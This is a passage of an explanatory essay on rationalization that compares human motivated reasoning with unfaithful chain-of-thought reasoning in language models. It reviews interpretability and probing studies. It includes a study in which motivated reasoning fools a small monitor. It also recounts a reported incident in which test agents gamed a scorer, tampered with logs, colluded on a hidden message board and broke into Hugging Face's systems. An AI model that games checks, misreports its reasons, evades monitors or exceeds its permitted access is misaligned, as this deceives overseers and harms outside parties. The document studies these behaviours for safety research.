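The reply doesn't rule out rationalization in every participant. One who is determined to condemn the couple could refuse to believe in the happy ending *because* it leaves her without an argument, which would make her disbelief another excuse. One test is whether she doubts such assurances in other stories. Suppose a brother and sister secretly climb a dangerous cliff together once, don't get hurt, and are closer for it. If she accepts that story but rejects the other, disgust may determine what she finds credible. If she doubts both, she is probably just a cautious reader. Without such a comparison, the interviews fit both the biased-search view and the view that participants were honestly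 reporting what they thought.

### Why the same behaviour fits many goals

All of these experiments assume that people are competent at getting what they want. When nine out of ten coin flippers end up with the better task, we conclude that they wanted it. Without the assumption of competence, the result could also mean that they wanted the dull task and were very bad at getting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot rule out suggestions of this sort. Their subject is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a computer program observes what people do and tries to work out what they want. Human observers face the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent using three terms:

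- **A reward function, R,** gives a score to every action in every situation. It represents what the agent wants.
- **A planner, p,** turns a reward function into behaviour. It includes all of the agent's skills, mistakes and biases.
- **A policy, π,** is the resulting behaviour, a complete list of what the agent does in each situation.

The observer knows the agent's policy π, which is what the agent would do in every possible situation, and has to find a planner p and a reward function R for which p(R) = π. Any reward function will do, because it can be paired with a planner that produces π no matter which reward function it receives. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the observer already knows π.

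Suppose the newspaper man sometimes gives Dana too much change and sometimes too little. She keeps the extra and complains when she gets too little. At least four pairs fit this behaviour.

| What Dana wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| As much money as she can get | Competently |
| To pay exactly what she owes | Carelessly, since she notices mistakes only when they cost her money |
| As little money as possible | Perversely, always doing whatever serves her goal worst |
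| Nothing at all | By fixed habit, keeping extra change and complaining when it is short |

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, doesn't rule out the last two rows, even though most people would dismiss those rows as silly. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

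1. Any pair that fits the behaviour is enough to reconstruct the behaviour. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. The "wants nothing" pair consists of the behaviour plus a few extra instructions, so it is about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the third row, adds almost nothing to the program. Every sensible pair therefore has a perverse twin that is about equally simple.
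4. A sensible pair also has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. It is therefore probably more complex than the silly ones.

The first three steps hold for any reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-letter name, but only by deciding the answer in advance. The fourth step is an argument, not a proof. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's biases vary in ways that nobody can summarize briefly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, more so for chocolate than for wine. People in different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently. The fourth step would fail if somebody found a short formula for separating goals from mistakes, but the perverse twins would still exist.

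The rule behind algorithmic intent attributes a goal wherever the goal predicts behaviour more briefly than the mechanism does. This gives little reason to choose between goals when their descriptions predict the same behaviour and are similar in length. "She wants the books in disorder and always does the opposite of what would help" predicts the same behaviour as "She wants the books in order" and is only a little longer. A short description can also pick out the wrong goal. When a wasp drowns in a trap baited with sugar water, the goal of reaching the bottom of the trap predicts its path better than the goal of eating sugar. We still think the wasp wanted the sugar, because we assume that it has a normal appetite for a wasp and understands traps poorly.

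### What narrows the choice

People nevertheless judge one another's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions*. Dennett's intentional stance starts from one such assumption, that the agent is rational. This is too strong for studying rationalization because it leaves no room for honest mistakes.

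A weaker assumption is that people make mistakes, but about equally often in either direction. Imagine that the newspaper man gives Dana the wrong change 20 times, ten times in her favour and ten times in his. She points out nine of the errors that cost her money and one that benefits her. If she were honest and noticed half of all errors of each kind, she would produce a pattern at least this lopsided about once in 8,700 trials. An observer who accepts the assumption can be nearly certain that Dana is not simply careless.

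But the second row of the table describes a different kind of carelessness, in which Dana is honest but notices only the errors that cost her money. Observing more errors at the newsstand can't rule this out. This explanation is close to the biased-search view, because it places the fault in how she handles evidence. The explanation that she competently pursues a desire for money she doesn't acknowledge is closer to the hidden-aim view. The two views may therefore be explaining the same behaviour, with the hidden-aim view attributing more of it to what Dana wants and the biased-search view more to how she decides.

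An intervention can help distinguish carelessness from a hidden aim. Suppose a friend points to the $20 bill in Dana's hand and says that the man has made a mistake. If she just hadn't noticed, she will give it back. If she wants the money, she will keep it or start talking about wet newspapers. In the original story she noticed the error at once, so "honest and careless" doesn't describe her well.

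Even this test works only if we assume that Dana decides in much the same way whether or not her friend is there. A stubborn defender could say that she is honest but gets confused when people point at her money, and could invent another kind of confusion to explain the next experiment, just as an accuser can invent another hidden motive. The film, coin and debating experiments need the same assumption. They change what people gain, or what excuse they have, and we can attribute the difference in behaviour to a goal only if we assume that people still decide in much the same way.

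Asking Dana what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because her answers are part of the behaviour to be explained. A sincere denial is equally consistent with a hidden aim and an innocent mistake. Her answers are useful only if we also assume something about when people report their motives correctly, and the studies of choice blindness and of the stockings show how hard such an assumption is to justify.

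The remaining possibility is to look at how the agent reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let him beat her, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She might want his money and be relying on the odds. She might also make the same call because she is attracted to him, takes his confidence as a sign that he will win, and wants to flatter him by losing.

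If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to tell the two motives apart, even though this move doesn't distinguish them. One version would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above one half. The other would estimate that chance from Bob's manner and call when it was below one half. The observer would still have to check that the variable labelled "Bob's behaviour" really tracks Bob's behaviour. Dana's motives are harder to identify this way, because nobody has labelled the parts of her brain.

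## AI systems whose stated reasons differ from what moved them

A language model is easier to examine than Dana's brain, but harder to understand than Alice's poker program. It writes text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers can record every number it computes and rerun it with one word of the input changed. But those numbers depend on what the model learned in training, so no programmer has labelled them.

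Many models write out reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and call it *faithful* to the degree that it reports what actually drove the answer. It can be unfaithful because a model learns to write explanations by predicting ones that people have written, then learns to give better answers from rewards, and neither process normally compares an explanation with the computation behind the answer. The answer can also depend on anything in the input, including things that explanations rarely mention. On an easy question, the answer may be nearly fixed before the model starts writing.

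Still, writing out steps sometimes helps a model with a hard problem, as it helps a person multiply large numbers on paper. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. A chain of thought is therefore more like the excuses Dana makes while she is still at the newsstand than like an explanation she gives the next day.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can follow a misleading cue in its input and then explain its answer without mentioning the cue. Later studies have looked inside models or changed their training to find out how such explanations arise.

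### Explaining a sum

The simplest mismatch involves no cue. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. They approximated the model's workings with *features*, patterns of activity that each tend to accompany a recognizable idea, such as "a number ending in 6". They then mapped which features strengthened or weakened others as the model worked out an answer.

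For 36 + 59, one group of the model's features estimated the sum at about 92, and another computed from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The features do seem to perform the addition. The one for "6 plus 9" also helped the model predict the year of a journal article from its volume number. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 6 plus 9 ends in 5 and 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

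The model's claim that it carried the 1 looks like Nisbett and Wilson's account of the stocking shoppers. Anyone who had never seen inside the model would have guessed the same, so its answer shows no special knowledge of itself. It also had nothing obvious to gain by giving this explanation. Sandis's complaint about the shoppers applies too, because "how did you get that?" can be a request for a way to reach 95 rather than for a report of what happened, and the model's reply is a good answer to that request.

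### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Anthropic also describes a case in which Claude received a wrong hint on a hard maths problem and made up a plausible argument for agreeing with the user. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly, by 5. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4.

The trace showed that the model worked backwards from 4, the number the user had suggested. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model chose 0.8 as the cosine, since 5 × 0.8 = 4. (The true cosine is about 0.76.) In the written reasoning, 0.8 looked like a step towards the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the number the user suggested, the model wrote reasoning that ended at the new number.

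In one comparison, the problem needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can work out, and the model kept reaching the right answer whatever the user suggested. In the other, the model had to find the cosine without a hint. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation. The researchers called this second case "bullshitting" in Frankfurt's sense, which D'Cruz also applies to people who rationalize.

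The hinted case is good evidence of a biased search, because the reasoning changed when the researchers changed its supposed cause. It is weaker evidence about why the hint mattered, because the method doesn't show why the model used the user's number and captures only part of what a model computes. The researchers also chose these examples because the method worked on them, so they don't show how often such reasoning occurs.

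### Detecting a hint that the reasoning leaves out

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied hints on a much larger scale in *Catching rationalization in the act*. They used three fairly small models that anyone can download: Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B. The questions came from four multiple-choice tests covering general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense.

Each model answered each question once without a hint, then again with a hint towards each option in turn. The hint was a statement that an expert favoured the option, a prompt that showed the model as having already chosen it, or a tag in the prompt that labelled it as correct.

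Mirtaheri and Belkin sorted the replies by comparing them with the answer the model gave without a hint.

- **Motivated:** the model switched to the hinted option.
- **Resistant:** the model kept its original answer, although the hint favoured another.
- **Aligned:** the hint favoured the answer that the model had given anyway.

Very few replies switched to an option that the hint didn't favour, so the motivated replies are unlikely to be random changes. Models switched most often when they were shown as having already chosen an option, and least often with the tags. They switched more often on common-sense questions than on algebra.

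A reader who sees only the reply to a hinted question can't easily tell whether it is motivated or aligned, since both kinds end at the hinted option and may give the same argument for it. Gascón's student poses the same problem, because she would say that she loved knowledge whether or not she did. Mirtaheri and Belkin therefore trained *probes*, small programs that learn to predict a reply's category from the model's internal activity. For the expert and tag hints, they left out every reply whose reasoning contained a word such as "hint" or "expert".

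The measure of success was *AUC*, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case higher than a randomly chosen case of another kind. Guessing would give 50%. Probes that read the model's activity before it had written any reasoning scored between 65% and 82% at telling motivated cases from all others.

When the task was only to separate motivated from aligned replies, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole chain of thought. Probes that read activity at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

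Other probes predicted which option the hint had favoured. In one example, with Qwen and an expert's hint, they were right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning and 95% at the end, but in the middle their accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Probes could also recover the hint when the model had resisted it, so information about a hint can be present without deciding the answer. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that the model puts the hint aside and returns to it when it has to answer.

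The early probes might be detecting uncertainty rather than a plan to defend the hint, because a model that is unsure of an answer is more likely to switch. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features their probes use or whether those features cause the switching.

"Motivated" also means less here than it does for Dana. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question is often right to defer to an expert. If she then gave only the expert's conclusion and some arguments for it, her explanation would be incomplete, but she might have been trying to find the truth throughout. The results fit the biased-search view, or the view that the model is honestly mistaken about what influenced it, and they give no evidence of a further aim.

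### Justifying what training rewarded

In the hint studies, the bias comes from the prompt. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) instead trained a bias into the model through *reinforcement learning*, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. They then gave the model instructions that conflicted with its training.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. In one, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, it advised people on choices, and they rewarded it for recommending the safe option, the risky option, the immediate payoff or the larger delayed payoff. Each training set had only 230 to 238 prompts. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 replies to every prompt, and the training used the highest- and lowest-scoring replies.

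When testing the models, Howe and Carroll gave them a "constitution", a list of principles that conflicted with their training. For example, a model trained to recommend the immediate payoff was instructed to favour long-term benefit. As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and increasingly reinterpreted its principles to fit what they had learned to do. One model reasoned that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and lead them to fight racism.

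A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and its ratings rose over training in all five settings. One of the researchers checked 50 of the ratings by hand. The researcher and the model agreed exactly on 27 and were within a point on 46, which is fairly good agreement for such a vague quality.

A model trained towards safety explained away instructions to take risks, and one trained towards risk explained away instructions to be safe. Howe and Carroll chose which way each model was trained, so differences between the merits of risk and safety can't explain why the models argued for opposite sides.

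Howe and Carroll then tested whether the reasoning would mislead a monitor, a second model that checks the first one's output. Their monitor was the original Llama 3 8B, the same size as the model it was checking. In a growing number of cases, it correctly spotted a violation when it saw only the final answer, but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. The larger Gemini model did much better, and the reasoning misled it in at most two of about 60 cases. Howe and Carroll point out that companies often use small monitors because they are cheaper and faster.

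Their results also show why checking faithfulness isn't enough. A chain of thought might accurately report the considerations that led a model to its answer, even though training had biased how the model weighed them. Such reasoning would be faithful but still motivated. D'Cruz's detective could likewise truthfully report every lead he followed and every reason he had for dismissing the ones that pointed to his son.

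Howe and Carroll ran each version of the experiment only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary. In the advice settings, the main prompt had the model state what it thought was the right answer before going through the constitution, which encourages it to justify a conclusion it has already reached. A stricter prompt without this step usually produced the same trend, though less smoothly. All the training examples conflicted with the later instructions, which is unlikely to happen in a commercial product.

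### Reasons that follow the first answer

A model can also start with a preference that nobody deliberately introduced. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) tested Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B on multiple-choice questions. They used the probability a model gave each option before reasoning as a rough measure of its prior belief.

They measured the strength of that belief by *entropy*, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one option and 1 means it is spread evenly. Probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, for example, give an entropy of about 0.12, which counts as a strong belief.

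For a question Q, reasoning R and answer A, they split the process into two stages:

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

The first term on the right is the probability that the model writes that reasoning, and the second is the probability that it then gives that answer. Prior belief could affect either stage. Schwitzgebel and Ellis make a similar point about a distorting factor.

Wan and colleagues found signs of both, mainly with Mistral on common-sense questions. When Mistral started with a strong belief, its reasoning was shorter, focused on supporting one option and did less to rule out the others. It also usually kept its initial answer. In a further test, one model read another model's reasoning for an answer that the reader had not initially chosen. The table shows how often the reader accepted that answer.

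| Type of question | Writer and reader | Strong prior belief | Middling | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Mistral to OLMo2 | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Common sense | OLMo2 to Mistral | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| Social situations | Mistral to OLMo2 | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Social situations | OLMo2 to Mistral | 38% | 57% | 70% |

A strong belief makes a model harder to persuade, but that isn't always a fault. The reader of the ice cream study was right to doubt an argument for a surprising conclusion. The questions that produced strong beliefs also differed in other ways from those that produced weak ones, which may explain part of the pattern.

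If models are biased in what they recall, giving them the relevant facts should make their reasoning more useful. Wan and colleagues used one set of questions in versions with and without such facts. Reasoning raised Mistral's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points without the facts and by 7.4 with them. Llama's gain rose from 2.6 to 5.7, but OLMo2's fell from 3.5 to 2.6. The prediction held for two of the three models, which is modest support for the biased-search view. That view doesn't require the models to have any aim beyond giving an answer.

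### Training on reasons invented afterwards

Cushman thinks people can learn by inventing reasons for actions that were already sensible. Some AI developers do something similar on purpose. They give a model a question and a good answer, and have it write reasoning that connects the two. They then train a second model on this reasoning so that it can produce similar reasoning without seeing the answer.

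Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how far such reasoning depends on the answer. One of their measures counts words that appear in the answer but not in the question. Another, *trajectory anchoring*, compares how uncertain the model is about each next token with and without the answer in view:

average over tokens of [uncertainty without the answer − uncertainty with the answer]

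If seeing the answer makes every next word much easier to predict, the answer is steering the reasoning, even if it never appears there.

Telling Qwen3-4B-Thinking not to reveal the answer until the end, an obvious remedy, reduced the overlap in words but *increased* trajectory anchoring. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of something and so keep checking whether they are thinking of it. The increase may have a simpler explanation, because a model can avoid the words of an answer only by using the answer to decide which words to avoid, so its choice of words should depend more on the answer.

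When a model is told to hide an answer, its behavior is a little like the pretense D'Cruz describes, since it imitates an inquiry whose result is already available to it. But it does so on instruction, and the study doesn't show that it could mistake the imitation for a real inquiry.

An outline of the steps that left out their content, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5", worked better. Models trained on reasoning written from these outlines scored up to 10 points higher than those trained on reasoning that hid the answer. This supports the part of Cushman's theory that says learners can gain something from reasons invented afterwards, but adds that they gain less when those reasons make sense only to someone who already knows the conclusion.

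### What an aim could be in a language model

Saying that a model's explanation has an aim could mean that the model represents some outcome and uses that representation to choose what to write. It could also mean only that training rewarded outputs with a certain effect, as natural selection rewarded the firefly's flash. An explanation may also have no aim, as with the explanation of the sum.

Anthropic's researchers examined a model in which two of these possibilities occur together. Marks and colleagues had trained it on invented documents about the preferences of a *reward model*, a program that scores answers during training. The preferences described included chocolate in recipes and, in poems, a final verse about the poem itself. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of these preferences, including the one for chocolate. The model also began to add verses about the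 poem more often, although this training didn't reward it for doing so.

The trace suggested that the model starts an extra verse because it represents the reward model's preferences and uses them when it writes. A feature for these preferences was active in all 100 conversations the researchers tried, but in only one of 100 when they presented the same short texts outside a conversation. When they suppressed this feature and others like it, the probability that the model would start an extra verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

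When the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, by contrast, most of the influence came from ordinary cooking features and only a little from features for the reward model's preferences. That is closer to a habit, like the tennis player's rush to the net, but habit wasn't the whole cause, because suppressing the preference features still changed the answer to "vegetables". An observer who saw only the recipes and poems could easily have explained both the same way, and applying the rule behind algorithmic intent wouldn't have distinguished them.

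Howe and Carroll's models have ends in the sense that training selected for certain recommendations, but it is unknown whether the models represent those recommendations as something to achieve. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, training rewarded the recommendation and not the argument for it, so misleading the monitor was probably a by-product. That could change if developers penalized suspicious reasoning. Howe and Carroll cite earlier work in which models trained with such a penalty kept behaving badly but learned not to reveal it in their reasoning.

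### What it could mean for a model to be unaware

Asking whether a language model can report what caused its answer doesn't require deciding whether it is conscious. For a model, "unaware" can mean unable to report that cause. This is stricter than the sense D'Cruz's cases required for people, in which a person only fails to notice her aim's influence while she is talking.

A model that leaves a hint out of its chain of thought may still be aware of the hint, and might mention it if asked. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes don't show whether the model is aware either, because a probe can recover information that the model can't put into words, just as a doctor can measure blood pressure that the patient can't feel. The addition example is better evidence of unawareness, because the researchers asked the model how it got the sum and its explanation was wrong.

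The model that favoured chocolate is harder to classify. Its training penalized it for mentioning the reward model's preferences, and it did not disclose them when asked. It might have lost the ability to report them, or it might have kept the ability but learned not to use it. Only the second would resemble lying. Researchers could look for a difference by asking about the preferences in many ways, including some unlike anything in training.

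| Case | Is there an end? | Can the model report the cause? | Closest human view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | No sign of one | Apparently not | Honest mistake |
| The suggested cosine | It represents the number to reach, but any further end is unknown | Unknown | Biased search |
| Planted hints (Mirtaheri and Belkin) | None established | Unknown | Biased search or honest mistake |
| Conflicting instructions (Howe and Carroll) | Training selected for one | Unknown | Biased search, possibly a hidden aim |
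| Strong first answers (Wan and colleagues) | None established | Unknown | Biased search |
| Hidden answers (Peng and colleagues) | The prompt sets one | Unknown | Half pretending, and learning from invented reasons |
| Chocolate and verses | It represents one, and training selected for it | It doesn't, perhaps because of the penalty | Hidden aim or lying |

A sceptic can reply that all these comparisons credit the models with too much. Human explanations usually give respectable reasons drawn from the subject at hand, and a program trained to predict them will produce similar ones. People explain sums by describing carrying, for example, and they rarely explain an exam answer by saying that somebody leaked it. On this reading, the model's text imitates such explanations and doesn't describe the model, so the model is neither mistaken about itself nor hiding anything.

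Imitation explains the sum very well. It also explains more of the cosine case than one might expect, since worked solutions in books nearly always arrive at the stated answer, and a good imitation would too. But the imitation then includes choosing a false intermediate step because it leads to the desired conclusion, which is biased reasoning even if the model learned it by imitation. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers probably also learned from other people what to say about stockings.

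The sceptic has a stronger case about hidden aims. None of these studies applied Ward Jones's test for goals, which would mean refuting the model's argument, seeing whether it produced a new one for the same conclusion, and checking whether it did so less readily when the conclusion no longer matched its training.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

What moved a system matters more when the system can act as well as write. An *agent* is a model that carries out tasks by using software over many steps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

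OpenAI let three outside investigators work on its premises for a total of six days. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a research nonprofit, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another research organization.

In a short post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every problem in the test. They then worked together for several days to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately communicated through an unauthorized message board. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), some problems were impossible to solve honestly, and the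 attack on Hugging Face became part of the agents' research into the scorer.

According to *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* (2026), a summary on noze's company blog, the motive the investigators reconstructed was likewise to understand how the scorer worked. The order of events supports this, because agents that already had a general way to cheat had less need of other people's answers but still needed the scorer to accept their submissions. This motive also explains the attack better than hostility to Hugging Face would, since the agents spent so much of their other effort on the scorer.

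The agents' own words are a second kind of evidence. Some discussed "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm". One wrote in its chain of thought that it should obey the collective, then tried to delay, and then seems to have agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task. If it did agree, it wasn't simply trying to get the highest score for itself.

The AI system might have represented the group's success as a goal in itself. It might also have followed other agents' instructions because training had made it follow instructions, or continued a conversation about loyalty as such conversations usually go. Its behaviour and words fit all of these explanations, much as Dana's behaviour at the newsstand fits several goals.

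According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to analyze it. Mother Jones reports that the investigators found such agents unreliable at this kind of work. They noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the model would sabotage the investigation, though he expects this to become a more serious worry with future models.

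The conclusion about the scorer is plausible because it depends on what the agents did as well as what they wrote. But it explains only a single series of events, and nobody has published an experiment that changed the supposed motive. One could rerun the test in a closed simulation and give the agents a full description of the scorer. If their motive was to understand it, they should then lose interest in breaking into outside systems. If they attacked anyway, the proposed motive would be wrong or incomplete.

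Even a successful experiment of this kind would explain only what the agents were trying to do, not how they came to do it. METR has called for investigations of such incidents to cover both. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR proposes that investigators find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

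### Checking a stated reason

The most useful way to check a stated reason is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose a manager asks a model to compare two job applicants, Ann and Ben, and mentions that she liked Ann when they met. The model recommends Ann and says that she has more experience. The manager can rerun the question several times in each of these versions:

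1. She removes the remark about liking Ann.
2. She restores the remark but gives the applicants equal experience.
3. She restores Ann's experience and says that she liked Ben.

If the recommendation changes with the remark but not with the experience, the stated reason wasn't what moved the model. If it changes with either one, the stated reason was real but incomplete. If neither change alone makes a difference, each cause may have been enough by itself, and she would have to remove both at once to check.

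When a model doesn't mention a cause, that is usually weak evidence that the cause played no part. Suppose, for illustration, that a model mentions a hint in 30% of the cases where the hint changed its answer, and in 2% of the cases where it didn't. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the hint changed the answer should become about 94% confident if the model mentions it (odds of 0.30/0.02, or 15 to 1). If the model doesn't mention it, her confidence should fall only to about 42% (odds of 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71 to 1).

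These numbers would change if the model readily admitted to being influenced. People often apologize when challenged, and a model trained on their words may do the same. If the manager asks, "Did you just agree with me?", the model may say yes even though it would have recommended Ann anyway. In Mirtaheri and Belkin's aligned replies, too, a model would be wrong to claim that it switched because of the hint, so admissions need to be checked just as denials do.

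If the model followed the manager's remark but cited experience, that doesn't show it was deceiving her. It might be unable to report the influence, or it might only have written what people usually write about job applicants. The manager would have better evidence of deceit if the model named her remark as the cause when told that nobody involved in the hiring would read its reasoning, but left it out when told that she would read it.
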